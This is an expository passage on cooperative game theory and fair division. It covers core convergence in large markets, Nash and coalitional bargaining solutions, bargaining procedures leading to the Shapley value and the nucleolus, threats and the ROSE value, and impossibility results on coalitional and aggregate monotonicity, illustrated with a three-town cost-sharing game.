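Each rule described so far calculates a division from the worths of the coalitions. Some economists would object to this approach. The core already uses the worths to exclude every division that some group would reject. Whether the three towns then settle on (120, 0, 0) or (0, 60, 60) depends, they would argue, on facts not included in the seven worths, such as how long each mayor can wait and which precedents the towns respect. Two groups of towns with identical savings could therefore reach different agreements without anyone making a mistake. On this view, a theorist who names a single division is either guessing or making a moral judgement.

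### Few traders and many traders

In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) argued that contracts between small numbers of people are indeterminate, meaning that they have indefinitely many final settlements. A final settlement is an agreement that none of the parties would drop for a new one with someone else. For example, two people exchanging two goods have two quantities to fix. If they adjust the deal until they can no longer both gain, they satisfy only one equation in two unknowns, so a curve of possible agreements remains. Edgeworth thought the missing condition had to come from competition or ethical motives.

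To study the effect of competition, Edgeworth proposed starting with a simple market and gradually adding competitors, a method that HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* explains. Suppose one farmer owns two units of water and another owns none. Each values q units at 20q − 5q², so the first unit is worth 15 and the second is worth 5. Together they do best with one unit each, which is worth 30 in total, compared with 20 if they don't trade. The owner will not sell a unit for less than 5 and the buyer will not pay more than 15, so every price in between gives a core division.

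Suppose a second owner and a second buyer join, identical to the first two. In the core, the two owners must do equally well, and so must the two buyers, since otherwise the worse-off owner and the worse-off buyer could gain by trading with each other. Starr (2010) states this as a general theorem about copies of the same trader. At a price of 14, each owner ends up with 29 and each buyer with 1, so one owner and the two buyers have 31 between them. If these three left and shared the owner's water equally, they would have two thirds of a unit each, worth 33.3 in total, so the price of 14 is no longer in the core.

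At a price of 14, an owner would like to sell more than one unit and a buyer would like to buy less than one. A coalition with more buyers than owners satisfies both wishes. If the price is too low, a coalition with more owners than buyers does the same. As the market grows, the range of core prices shrinks:

| Owners and buyers | Lowest core price | Highest core price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 5 | 15 |
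| 2 of each | 8.33 | 11.67 |
| 3 of each | 9 | 11 |
| 10 of each | 9.74 | 10.26 |
| 100 of each | 9.97 | 10.03 |

The competitive price of 10 is the only price that stays in the core however large the market becomes. At this price, each owner wants to sell exactly one unit and each buyer wants to buy exactly one.

The range shrinks because larger markets allow coalitions that are only slightly unbalanced. In a market with ten owners and ten buyers, nine of the owners could leave with all ten buyers. They would have slightly less water per person, which would cost them only 0.26 in total compared with trading at a price of 10. If the price is above 10.26, leaving out one owner saves them more than that. In a market with two owners and two buyers, the smallest imbalance is one owner to two buyers, which loses much more of the gains from trade.

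Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the general result in 1963, for any number of goods and types of trader. They replicated an economy by adding identical copies of every trader. Under standard assumptions, including that traders prefer balanced bundles to extreme ones, any allocation that stays in the core no matter how many copies are added is a competitive equilibrium. This is the best argument for leaving the choice to the market. In a large economy, selfish traders who can freely make new agreements can settle on a price without an arbitrator or a theory of fairness.

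### Why competition does not settle the three-town game

The three towns have no such competitors. There is only one A, so B and C cannot bargain with it by threatening to deal with another town in the same position. Their situation is like the first row of the table, where the range of core prices is widest.

Even a hundred copies of each town would not shrink the core if each plant could serve only one town of each kind. Any coalition that left would have to split up into plants of the same kinds as before, and a division in the original core, repeated for every copy, gives the towns in each possible plant at least what they could save. An extra B with no A to join saves nothing, whereas an extra buyer in the water market is useful because the coalition can spread the water more thinly. This is consistent with Debreu and Scarf's result, because a market can have many competitive equilibria.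 For example, if a market has equal numbers of left and right gloves, any division of the price of a pair is competitive.

The argument against choosing a division seems strong as a point about prediction, but it is less persuasive as advice to a regulator who has to send each town a bill. A regulator who leaves A's share open between 0 and 120 in effect lets bargaining power determine it. Edgeworth listed ethical motives as well as competition among the missing conditions, and where there is little competition, more of the division depends on ethical motives.

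### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed another way to choose in 1950. Instead of asking what each coalition deserves, he asked what agreement rational bargainers would reach if any one of them could block it. Let dᵢ be player i's disagreement payoff, the amount the player gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains,

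(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ),

among outcomes that give nobody less than their disagreement payoff.

Nash originally derived this formula for two players from four conditions. The players should leave no joint gain unused. Players in identical positions should get the same. Measuring someone's utility on a different scale should not change the outcome. Finally, if the players would choose an outcome from a set, they should still choose it after some of the other outcomes become unavailable.

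In the three-town game, each town saves nothing if the talks fail, so the solution maximises the product of the three payments. If two towns receive different amounts, giving each the average of the two raises the product. For example, 50 × 30 is 1,500, but 40 × 40 is 1,600. The solution is therefore (40, 40, 40), with a product of 64,000, compared with 60,750 for the nucleolus and 55,000 for the Shapley value.

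The formula does not depend on what pairs can save. If A and B could save 90 together, the solution would still give them 80, and they would leave. Nash's model suits a negotiation in which nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but here some towns can gain without the agreement of the others.

### Maximising the product within the core

Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, take coalitions into account by choosing the core division with the highest product of payoffs. In the original three-town game, that division is again (40, 40, 40). If A and B can save 90 together, it is (45, 45, 30), the same as the Dutta–Ray solution. The two rules agree in every convex game in which some core division gives every player something, because the Dutta–Ray solution can be reached from any other core division by transfers from richer players to poorer ones, and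 such transfers raise the product.

Compte and Jehiel derive this rule from a model of bargaining among selfish players. In each round, a player chosen at random proposes a team and a division of its earnings. Only one team can form, and players value earnings less the later they arrive. Consider an equilibrium in which strategies do not depend on the history of the talks and everyone joins one team without delay. As the players become more patient, their payoffs in such an equilibrium approach the coalitional Nash solution. Players with no interest in equality can therefore end up at the division that Dutta and Ray recommended on egalitarian grounds. However, the model may have no equilibrium of this kind, even when the core is nonempty.

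Nash's formula subtracts what each player would get if the talks failed, but the coalitional solution makes no such subtraction for what a coalition could get on its own. Vohra and Ray (2025) derive this solution from axioms in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* and conclude that these alternatives act only as constraints. The amount A and B could save together affects the division only if it exceeds 80, because they would then leave unless they were given more.

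The same distinction can apply to a single player. Suppose C could save 30 by repairing its own plant. If C would collect this 30 while the talks were deadlocked, it is a disagreement payoff. The formula subtracts it before dividing the rest, so A, B and C get 30, 30 and 60. If C can collect it only by leaving the talks for good, it is an outside option and changes nothing, because C already gets 40 by staying.

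Most of Vohra and Ray's axioms adapt Nash's, but one is new. Suppose a rule chooses division x over division y, the only other option, and no coalition would block either one. Under the new axiom, there must be some way to enlarge every player's payoff, by the same factor in both divisions, so that the rule still chooses x when the coalitions' alternatives are unchanged.

One rule that this axiom excludes subtracts 1 from the payoffs of players 1 and 2, as a credit for what they could earn as a pair, and then maximises the product. For the divisions (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), the products are 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, so the rule selects both. If every payoff doubles but the credit stays at 1, the products are 50 and 72, and the rule selects only the second division. Vohra and Ray show that every other enlargement also removes the first division, so the rule violates the axiom. They call the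 axiom natural and weak, but an axiom like this is hard to judge apart from its consequences, and someone who thinks the pair deserves a credit has a reason to reject it.

Vohra and Ray also assume, as Dutta and Ray did, that a departing coalition would follow the same rule as the grand coalition. It would leave only if all its members gained. In the game where any two players earn 10 and all three earn 12, a departing pair would therefore split its 10 equally. The division (5, 5, 2) then survives, even though the core is empty. The player with 2 would like to leave with one of the others, but neither would gain. The divisions (5, 2, 5) and (2, 5, 5) survive for the same reason, and the rule does not choose among the three.

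In the glove market with one left glove, this approach gives the left-glove owner 1/2 and each right-glove owner 1/4. As with Dutta and Ray's approach, the agreement would break down if traders who left it could split their earnings unequally.

### One procedure for the Shapley value and one for the nucleolus

We could specify who may propose what and let the players bargain, instead of describing the result with a formula. The Nash programme is the search for bargaining procedures that lead to known rules.

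In 1996, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a procedure that leads to the Shapley value. In its simplest version, a mediator picks one town at random to propose a division. If both others accept, the division takes effect. If either refuses, the proposer drops out with what it can earn alone, and the remaining towns continue in the same way.

Suppose C makes the first proposal. If it fails, A and B will have 60 to share. Each is equally likely to propose next, and the proposer can keep everything, so each expects 30. C must therefore offer them 30 each and can keep 60. If B proposes first, it must offer A and C 15 each, which is what they would expect without B. If A proposes first, it can offer nothing, because B and C save nothing without A.

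| First proposer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 90 | 15 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The average is the Shapley value. In Hart and Mas-Colell's full version, a refusal usually leads to another round with the same players and only occasionally removes the proposer. The choice of first proposer then matters much less, and every proposal is close to (55, 40, 25).

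Iñarra and colleagues describe Roberto Serrano's 1995 procedure, which leads to the nucleolus and applies to bankruptcy problems, where the creditors' claims add up to more than the estate. In the associated game, a coalition's worth is what is left after the other creditors have received their claims in full. The three-town game has the same worths as a bankruptcy with an estate of 120 and claims of 120 for A, 90 for B and 60 for C. For example, A and B can count on 60, because C can claim at most 60 of the 120.

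The creditor with the largest claim, here A, proposes a division, and the others respond in turn. A creditor who accepts takes the offer and leaves. A creditor who refuses goes to court with A over the sum of that offer and A's current share. The court uses a rule from the Talmud, under which each side concedes to the other any part of the disputed amount that exceeds its own claim, and the court splits the rest equally.

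Suppose A asks for all 120. B refuses, and they go to court. B claims only 90, so it concedes 30 to A, and they split the other 90 equally. B leaves with 45 and A has 75. C also refuses, and goes to court with A over the 75. C claims only 60, so it concedes 15 to A, and they split the other 60 equally. C leaves with 30 and A ends up with 45. The result is the nucleolus, (45, 45, 30). A could have proposed this division at the start and avoided both disputes. Serrano proved that, in every bankruptcy problem, the nucleolus is the only division rational players reach.

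The towns are equally selfish in both procedures, and nobody has to accept an offer. A still gets 10 more under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure because the two procedures treat refusals differently. In Hart and Mas-Colell's, the others risk having to continue without A after a refusal, which would leave them with nothing. In Serrano's, a court splits the disputed money equally, whatever the two sides contributed. Choosing a procedure therefore requires a judgement about fairness, just as choosing a division does. A would argue for the first procedure and the other two towns for the second, so towns that cannot agree on a division may not agree on a procedure either.

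Even the random draw involves a judgement, because giving each town the same chance to propose counts towns instead of inhabitants. If B were always twice as likely as each of the other towns to make the next proposal, the average result would be (42.5, 55, 22.5), which is the weighted Shapley value when B has twice as many inhabitants as each of the others.

A procedure can still be useful to someone who already accepts the principle behind it. A mediator could run Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure without knowing what any coalition can save, as long as the towns know, but the court in Serrano's procedure needs to know the claims. Platt (2008) notes in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* that such procedures often depend on information a planner is unlikely to have.

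To predict an agreement, we need to know which procedure the players use. Polanski and Vega-Redondo, in *Coalition bargaining in repeated games*, point out that published models lead to the Shapley value, the nucleolus or a point in the core depending on their details, and that small changes in the rules can greatly change the outcome.

The procedure can also determine whether the players reach the core. In the glove market, Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure leads to the Shapley value, which is outside the core. Two traders could gain by leaving together, but the procedure does not let them.

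Allowing coalitions to leave does not always solve the problem. Platt examines a procedure by Roger Lagunoff in which players speak in a fixed order, each naming a coalition and a division. A coalition forms if all its members name it and agree on the division. Suppose three players currently get 1, 4 and 1. Players 1 and 3 could leave together and get 2 each, which would leave player 2 with nothing. Players 2 and 3 could leave together and get 3 each. If player 1 proposes leaving with player 3, player 2 speaks next and offers player 3 a payoff of 3. Player 1 would then end up alone with nothing, so player 1 does better by proposing nothing. The division (1, 4, 1) persists, even though players 1 and 3 could both do better by leaving together. This is also a problem for Edgeworth's position, because freedom to make new agreements does not always lead to a final settlement in his sense.

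### When players cannot pay one another

So far the players have been able to transfer money, which lets a single number describe what a coalition can do. When they cannot, the description must include all the combinations of payoffs that each coalition's members can reach. This is called a game without transferable utility.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies players who live so far apart in the universe that they never interact. If they reason in similar ways, each can treat its own choice as evidence about what the others choose. Each may then have a reason to work partly for the others' goals, since doing so is evidence that the others are doing the same. The players cannot bargain or sign a contract, so each has to work out independently which compromise to follow, and the core is not enough to settle this because it contains many.

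In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each have three options. Each cell lists what the choice produces for players 1, 2 and 3, and a player's payoff is the total of what all three produce for it:

| Player | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If all three choose option 1, each gets 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Treutlein uses it as the disagreement point.

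To find the Nash bargaining solution, suppose players 1 and 2 each devote a fraction t of their effort to option 3 and the rest to option 2, while player 3 stays with option 1. The payoffs are 5 − t each for players 1 and 2 and 3 + 4t for player 3. The product of the gains is (2 − t) × (2 − t) × 4t, which is highest at t = 2/3, where the payoffs are about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67).

Player 3 gains the most from this compromise, although player 3 does nothing for the others. Players 1 and 2 can secure 5 each by both choosing option 2, whatever player 3 does, so the Nash solution is unstable. The core contains (5, 5, 3), which leaves player 3 no better off than without cooperation.

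Player 3 gets exactly 3 at every point in the core. It can get more only if player 1 or 2 puts effort into option 3, and they could then both gain by moving that effort to option 2, even if player 3 stopped helping them. This causes a problem for the coalitional Nash solution if gains are measured from the Nash equilibrium. Player 3's gain is then zero throughout the core, so the product of the players' gains is also zero and cannot distinguish (5, 5, 3) from another core outcome such as (5.1, 4.5, 3). Multiplying the payoffs themselves would select (5, 5, 3). But when utility is not money, the zero point of each player's scale is arbitrary, and changing it can change the result.

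Treutlein proves that the core is never empty if utilities are additively separable, which means that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players, as in this example. The proof uses a 1967 theorem by Scarf. It allows players outside a departing coalition to form their own coalitions and choose any compromise that is efficient for their members, but not to harm the departing players purely as punishment.

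A stable outcome may still leave someone worse off than the Nash equilibrium. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 each have a personal project that produces 5 for themselves and 5 for player 3. Each can instead work on a goal they share, which produces 4 for player 1, 4 for player 2 and nothing for player 3. Player 3 can produce 5 for itself. If everyone acts independently, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). If players 1 and 2 cooperate on their shared goal, the payoffs are (8, 8, 5). Players 1 and 2 also have a third option that helps everyone, but they would do better as a pair, without player 3, than under any combination of options that gives player 3 at least 15. Every stable outcome therefore gives player 3 less than its Nash equilibrium payoff.

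Treutlein takes this as strong evidence that the Nash equilibrium is the wrong disagreement point. Player 3's payoff of 15 depended on the other two failing to cooperate, and they have no reason to guarantee that payoff. He suggests using the best payoff each player could get if the others formed the efficient coalitions that were worst for that player. But in the example where players 1 and 2 can secure 5 each, this disagreement point is again (3, 3, 3), so Nash bargaining still gives the unstable outcome. The suggestion allows a stable agreement but does not select one, and Treutlein lists the choice of a stable solution as an open question.

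The theorem about the core also depends on how pessimistic a departing player is. Vohra and Ray describe three countries whose efforts to control pollution benefit all of them equally. If the countries are identical, each gets 3.46 under full cooperation and 2.67 if they all act separately. Their payoffs are sums of separate contributions, so Treutlein's result applies. On his assumption, a country that leaves must allow for the other two splitting up as well, so it stays. Vohra and Ray instead predict that the other two would continue to cooperate, because this gives them 2.89 each rather than 2.67. The country that left would then get 3.50, slightly more than 3.46. Any of the three could gain by leaving in this way, and the total is too small to give each of them 3.50, so full cooperation is unstable even if the countries can pay one another.

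Treutlein mentions several older values for games without transferable utility that might help. John Harsanyi's 1963 value extends dividends to these games. Weights put the players' utilities on a common scale, each coalition gives its members equal dividends on that scale, and the weights must make the final payoffs feasible. Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen's value, from 1989 and 1992, extends the average of marginal contributions to coalitions that can exchange utility only at certain rates. Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure leads to the Maschler–Owen value when the players cannot transfer utility to one another. Ju and Vidal-Puga's *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* describes a procedure with counteroffers and partial agreements that leads to Shapley's own extension of his value.

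All three extensions agree with the Nash solution when only the grand coalition can achieve anything, and with the Shapley value when players can transfer utility. But the Shapley value can lie outside the core, so none of the extensions guarantees a stable outcome.

### Threats and the disagreement point

The Nash solution depends on what happens if the talks fail, so players may try to make failure worse for one another. In Nash's 1953 model of this, each player first commits to an action to take if there is no agreement, and the resulting payoffs become the disagreement point. In equilibrium, neither player can get a better bargain by committing to a different action.

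Treutlein gives an example with two players. Each cell shows player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 acts for itself | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 acts for itself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both act for themselves, each gets 3, and Nash bargaining from this point gives them 4 each. But player 2 can commit to harming player 1 if the talks fail, which would lower player 2's payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6. The disagreement point then becomes (−3, 2), and the bargaining solution moves to (2.5, 4.75). Player 1 now gets less than the 3 it would get if both acted for themselves.

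Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. People often cannot commit to carrying out a threat that would hurt them too. Rational players should also refuse to give in to coercion, since giving in rewards it. However, it is often hard to say what counts as coercion, because that depends on which outcome one considers normal.

The recent work that Treutlein recommends includes the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which someone writing under the name Diffractor introduced in 2022 in an attempt to remove the influence of threats. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders of the players, but it starts from the players' actions instead of the worths of coalitions. Its basic form assumes that the players can pay one another.

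Suppose player 1 comes first in the order and commits to acting for itself. Player 2's best reply gives player 2 a payoff of 3. If player 2 helped player 1 instead, the two would have 7 in total, so player 1 can pay player 2 enough to bring it up to 3 and keep 4. The best outcome for the pair is worth 8, so player 2 can offer to move to that outcome, guarantee player 1 its 4 and keep the other 4. The calculation is the same if player 2 comes first, so the ROSE value gives each player 4.

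The harmful action does not change the ROSE value. If player 2 came first and committed to it, player 1 would accept a worse deal, but there would be less to share. Player 2 could extract only 2 this way, whereas it could extract 4 by committing to act in its own interest. In Nash's model with payments allowed, the threat would instead give player 1 1.5 and player 2 the remaining 6.5. Diffractor proved more generally that the ROSE value does not change if every player gains a way to destroy the others' payoffs without reducing its own, provided the harm is the same whatever the victim does.

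Conditional threats still have some effect. Suppose player 2 could commit to an action that gives payoffs of (2, 5) if player 1 helps and (−3, 2) if not. Player 1's best reply would now be to help, so player 2 could secure 5 when it came first. The ROSE value would shift from 4 each to 3.5 for player 1 and 4.5 for player 2.

When players cannot pay one another, some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor did not manage to prove that every game has at least one. For games with payments, Diffractor proved that each player gets at least what it could secure alone, but did not prove the same for coalitions. The ROSE value therefore offers some protection against threats, but someone who wants a division in the core would have to add that requirement.

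## Must players gain when their coalition becomes more productive?

With four or more players, any rule that always picks a core division will sometimes pay a player less because a group that player belongs to has become more productive.

A rule is coalitionally monotonic if, when one coalition's worth rises and every other worth stays the same, it pays no member of that coalition less than before. Without this property, players can gain by keeping their own coalition less productive. If B knew a cheaper way for A and B to build their shared plant, and using it would reduce B's payment, B would have a reason to keep quiet. Hougaard, Keiding and Østerdal (2002), in *Monotonicity of Social Optima With Respect to Participation Constraints*, defend the property on these grounds, writing that "social values shall not prevent social progress".

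In the three-town game, suppose A and B can save 90 together instead of 60:

| Rule | A and B can save 60 | A and B can save 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 45, 45, 30 | 60, 45, 15 |
| Per capita nucleolus | 65, 35, 20 | 70, 40, 10 |
| Shapley value | 55, 40, 25 | 60, 45, 15 |
| Dutta–Ray solution | 40, 40, 40 | 45, 45, 30 |

Neither A nor B loses under any of these rules, although B gains nothing under the nucleolus. For three players, Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, found infinitely many rules that satisfy both core selection and coalitional monotonicity. According to *Considerations on the aggregate monotonicity of the nucleolus and the core-center* (Mirás Calvo, Quinteiro Sandomingo and Sánchez-Rodríguez, 2021), these rules include versions of the nucleolus, such as the per capita nucleolus, that give more weight to a single player's complaint than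 to a pair's.

### Young's impossibility theorem

Peyton Young proved in 1985 that, for games with five or more players, no rule that always selects a core division is coalitionally monotonic. Arin notes that the proof compares two games that each have only one core division, so any such rule must select that division.

The following two games work this way. In the first, the groups {3, 5} and {1, 2, 3} can earn 3 each, and the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} can earn 9 each. All five players together can earn 11, and any other group earns as much as the highest-earning of these groups it contains. Each player belongs to three of the five smaller groups, so the groups' payments add up to 3 × 11 = 33. Their worths also add up to 33, so each group must get exactly its worth, and the only core division is (0, 1, 2, 7, 1).

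Now suppose that {1, 2, 4, 5} and the grand coalition can both earn 12. By the same reasoning, the only core division is (3, 0, 0, 6, 3). Players 2 and 4 belong to both coalitions that improved, but each loses 1.

Housman and Clark extended the theorem to four players. We can prove this case with a market where buyers 1 and 2 face sellers 3 and 4 and every buyer–seller pair is worth 12. The four traders share 24, and in the core both buyers get the same amount, which can be anything from 0 to 12.

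Suppose buyer 2 opens a second shop and can now use both sellers' objects. Buyer 2 and the two sellers can then earn 24 without buyer 1, where they could earn only 12 before. No other coalition's worth changes. The new core contains a single division:

1. Buyer 1 adds nothing to the other three, so buyer 1 gets 0.
2. Either seller could still trade with buyer 1 for a gain of 12, so each seller must get at least 12.
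3. The sellers' payments use up the whole 24, so buyer 2 gets 0.

Buyer 2 belongs to the coalition that improved, so a coalitionally monotonic rule must have paid buyer 2 nothing in the original market. The same argument applies to the other traders:

| Trader who expands | Coalition whose worth rises to 24 | Only core division |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, with a second shop | {1, 3, 4} | 0, 0, 12, 12 |
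| Buyer 2, with a second shop | {2, 3, 4} | 0, 0, 12, 12 |
| Seller 3, with a second object | {1, 2, 3} | 12, 12, 0, 0 |
| Seller 4, with a second object | {1, 2, 4} | 12, 12, 0, 0 |

The rule would therefore have to give each of the four traders nothing in the original market, although they have 24 to share. This contradiction proves the theorem for four players. Adding players who contribute nothing extends the proof to any larger number of players, because every core division gives the added players zero.

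The loss occurs because the original market is balanced, and a second shop creates a shortage of objects that drives the price up to 12. At the fair-division point, each trader gets 6 and would lose all of it by expanding. Producers who restrict output to keep prices high respond to a similar incentive.

### Choosing a set of divisions does not help

With four or more players, a rule cannot avoid the problem by selecting several core divisions and leaving the final choice open. In *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, Izquierdo and Rafels call a rule coalitionally monotonic if, for every division it selected before a coalition improved, it selects one afterwards that pays no member of the coalition less. They prove that, with this many players, no rule that selects one or more core divisions has this property.

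Their proof also shows that the difficulty can arise even when the core contains more than one division. Suppose the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} are still worth 12, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} are worth only 9. If seller 3 now acquires a second object, so that {1, 2, 3} can earn 24, the core contains a range of divisions, but none gives seller 3 more than 3. The same limit applies to each of the other traders if that trader expands instead. In the original market, a monotonic rule could therefore give the four traders at most 12 in total, half of what they have to share.

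Izquierdo and Rafels prove the same impossibility for a larger set that contains the core, the bargaining set of Morton Davis and Michael Maschler. A division belongs to the bargaining set if every objection by one player against another has an answer. The objecting player proposes a coalition that excludes the other and makes all its members better off. The other player answers with a coalition that excludes the objector, matches the objector's offers to any shared members and gives its other members at least what they had under the original division.

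A different set does work, namely all weighted averages of the divisions that result when players join one at a time. If S becomes more productive, then in any order where its members arrive before everyone else, the last of them to arrive gets more. Only the next player, who is outside S, gets less. Other orders are unaffected, so no member of S loses. This set contains every core division, but outside convex games it also contains unstable ones.

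### Restricting attention to convex games

The Shapley value averages each player's marginal contributions over the joining orders with fixed weights, so it is coalitionally monotonic for every game. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that this also follows from the stronger condition on marginal contributions that Young used to characterise the value. In convex games, the Shapley value is also in the core.

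Hougaard and colleagues report that the Dutta–Ray solution is also coalitionally monotonic for convex games and that the nucleolus is not. The per capita nucleolus fails too, as Arin shows with a six-player game. Coalitions without player 1 earn nothing. Player 1 and any four others can earn 4, and all six can earn 10. The per capita nucleolus gives 5 to player 1 and 1 to each of the others.

Now suppose that players 1 to 5 can earn 8 without player 6, and all six can earn 12. Player 1 belongs to both coalitions that can now earn more, but player 1's payment under the per capita nucleolus falls from 5 to 86/21, or about 4.10. Players 2 to 5 get about 1.81 each, and player 6 gets about 0.67.

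Player 6 is now less necessary and gets only 0.67, so a pair such as players 2 and 6, which can earn nothing on its own, has less to lose per member by leaving. The per capita nucleolus partly offsets this by paying players 2 to 5 more and player 1 less. The Shapley value instead raises player 1's payment from 2.33 to 2.80. Both games are convex, so player 1's lower payment is a disadvantage of the per capita nucleolus even where the impossibility theorem does not apply.

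However, many games are not convex, and a convex game can stop being convex when a coalition becomes more productive. This happens in the three-town game once A and B can save more than 90. The Swedish water project game was not convex either. Young and colleagues calculate that under the Shapley value, three of its six groups would pay a total of 27.69 million kronor, although they could supply themselves together for 27.26 million.

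Arin shows that the natural approach of using the Shapley value for convex games and some other core rule elsewhere can make a player lose when the coalition becomes more productive. Suppose player 1 and any two of three other players can earn 4, all four can also earn only 4, and no other coalition earns anything. The only core division gives all 4 to player 1. If the four players together can now earn 8, the game becomes convex, and the Shapley value gives player 1 only 3, even though the total has doubled.

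### Games with an indispensable player

The two demands are also compatible when no coalition can earn anything without one particular player. Arin reports that he and Feltkamp found several coalitionally monotonic core rules for such games, and *Coalitional games* (2012) presents a family of them.

In the three-town game, player A is indispensable, and a simple rule works. It cuts the savings into slices and shares each slice equally among the towns needed to reach it. Without B, A and C can save at most 30, so savings above 30 require B. Without C, A and B can save at most 60, so savings above 60 require C as well.

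| Slice of the savings | Towns it needs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | A | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 60 | A, B | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 60 to 120 | A, B, C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 65 | 35 | 20 |

The rule gives a core division for any game of this kind with a nonempty core. A coalition S can earn v(S) without the outsiders, so no outsider shares in the slices up to v(S), and the members of S receive all of them. The rule is also coalitionally monotonic. When v(S) rises, outsiders may lose their share of some slices, which leaves more for the members.

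In the three-town game, this division is the same as the per capita nucleolus. The two rules give different divisions in Arin's six-player game, where the slices raise player 1's payment from 5 to 5.47 instead of cutting it. This approach does not extend to the market with two buyers and two sellers, because if any one trader leaves, the other three can still earn 12.

### Asking only that nobody loses when the total rises

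Nimrod Megiddo proposed a weaker requirement in 1974. A rule is aggregate monotonic if nobody's payment falls when v(N) rises and all other worths stay the same. The nucleolus fails even this test. Megiddo's counterexample had nine players. Hokari's *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games* (2000) shows that the nucleolus can fail with only four, even if the game is convex.

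Mirás Calvo and colleagues give an example with four players, in which players 1, 2 and 3 are helpers who earn nothing without player 4. With the paper's numbers multiplied by 20, player 4 and one helper can earn 10, player 4 and two helpers can earn 20, and all four players can earn 30. The nucleolus pays each helper 5 and player 4 15. If only the amount that all four can earn rises, from 30 to 32, each helper's payment rises to 6 and player 4's falls to 14.

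Each helper adds 10 by joining the other three players, and the nucleolus splits this amount equally between the helper and the other three. When the total rises by 2, each helper adds 12 and so gets 1 more. The three helpers together gain 3, which is more than the increase, so player 4 loses 1. The core-centre also cuts player 4's payment, from 15 to about 14.4. With only three players, neither rule has this problem.

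The failure can occur in practice. Young and colleagues consider a cost overrun of 4 million kronor in the Swedish project, which would raise the total from 83.82 to 87.82 million. Under the nucleolus, the bill for Kävlinge and Lomma would fall from 5.00 to 4.51 million while the other five groups paid more. The same thing happens, to a smaller extent, under a method that American planners used for reservoirs. This method charges each user the extra cost of serving it and divides the rest in proportion to users' remaining benefits. Under the per capita nucleolus, each of the six groups would pay an extra 0.67 million.

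Choosing the most equal core division does not satisfy aggregate monotonicity either. In a glove market with one left glove and two right ones, if a pair is worth 6 and the three traders together also earn 6, the left-glove owner gets everything. If the three traders can now earn 7 together, each right-glove owner can receive up to 1, and the most equal core division is (5, 1, 1). The left-glove owner loses 1 because the total rose by 1. Hougaard and colleagues prove more generally that, with three or more players, no rule that maximises a smooth, strictly concave measure of social welfare over the core is aggregate monotonic for all games with a nonempty core.

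The per capita nucleolus shows that core selection and aggregate monotonicity are compatible, but when the core is empty, it can give a negative payoff to a player who contributes nothing. Young and colleagues' 1982 paper left open whether a rule with both properties could avoid this defect. Calleja, Rafels and Tijs settled the question in *Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012). They proved that a rule with both properties can also treat interchangeable players equally, give everyone at least what they could earn alone whenever that is possible, and give a player who adds only their individual worth exactly that amount.

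Young and colleagues make a good case that aggregate monotonicity is enough for cost overruns. Participants usually agree on a method before they know the final cost, and once they agree, they abandon their alternatives, so only the total can change. The case is weaker before the agreement, when a town can still decide whether to look for a cheaper plant with one neighbour. It is also weaker for the buyer who considers opening a second shop, since the shop would change what a smaller coalition can earn but not the total.

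Mirás Calvo and colleagues cite Yair Tauman and Andriy Zapechelnyuk, who argue that even aggregate monotonicity is unreasonable in some contexts. In the example with three helpers, the additional 2 depends on all of them taking part, so each helper becomes harder to replace. Someone who thinks payments should reflect bargaining power could defend paying player 4 less.

Arin looks for an intermediate rule, one that is monotonic wherever the core allows it. No core rule satisfies the most direct version of this requirement, by essentially the same market argument. A weaker version allows a player to lose from an improvement only if the improvement belongs to a minimal set of changes that no single core division could accommodate. Arin leaves open whether any core rule satisfies this version for all games with a nonempty core, but shows that the nucleolus and the per capita nucleolus do not.

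### Giving up the core

The remaining option is to keep coalitional monotonicity and accept that the division will sometimes be unstable. In the market with two buyers and two sellers, the Shapley value gives each trader 6. If buyer 2 opens a second shop, the division becomes (3, 7, 7, 7), and buyer 2 gains 1. But buyer 1 and seller 3 now receive 10 together, and they could earn 12 by trading with each other.

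Izquierdo and Rafels quote Michael Maschler's advice to those who consider monotonicity essential because it provides incentives: "you should sometimes discard the core". Maschler was writing about rules that select a single division, and Izquierdo and Rafels point out that their theorem extends his advice to rules that select several.

Young and colleagues take the opposite view and prefer rules that choose from the core. They argue that a fair allocation should encourage people to cooperate, and that a division some group would reject does not do this. The same objection applies to the incentives that Maschler mentions. Buyer 2 has a reason to open the second shop only if the traders will still apply the Shapley value afterwards. If buyer 1 and seller 3 can leave, buyer 2 cannot count on receiving 7, so the rule's monotonicity provides little incentive.

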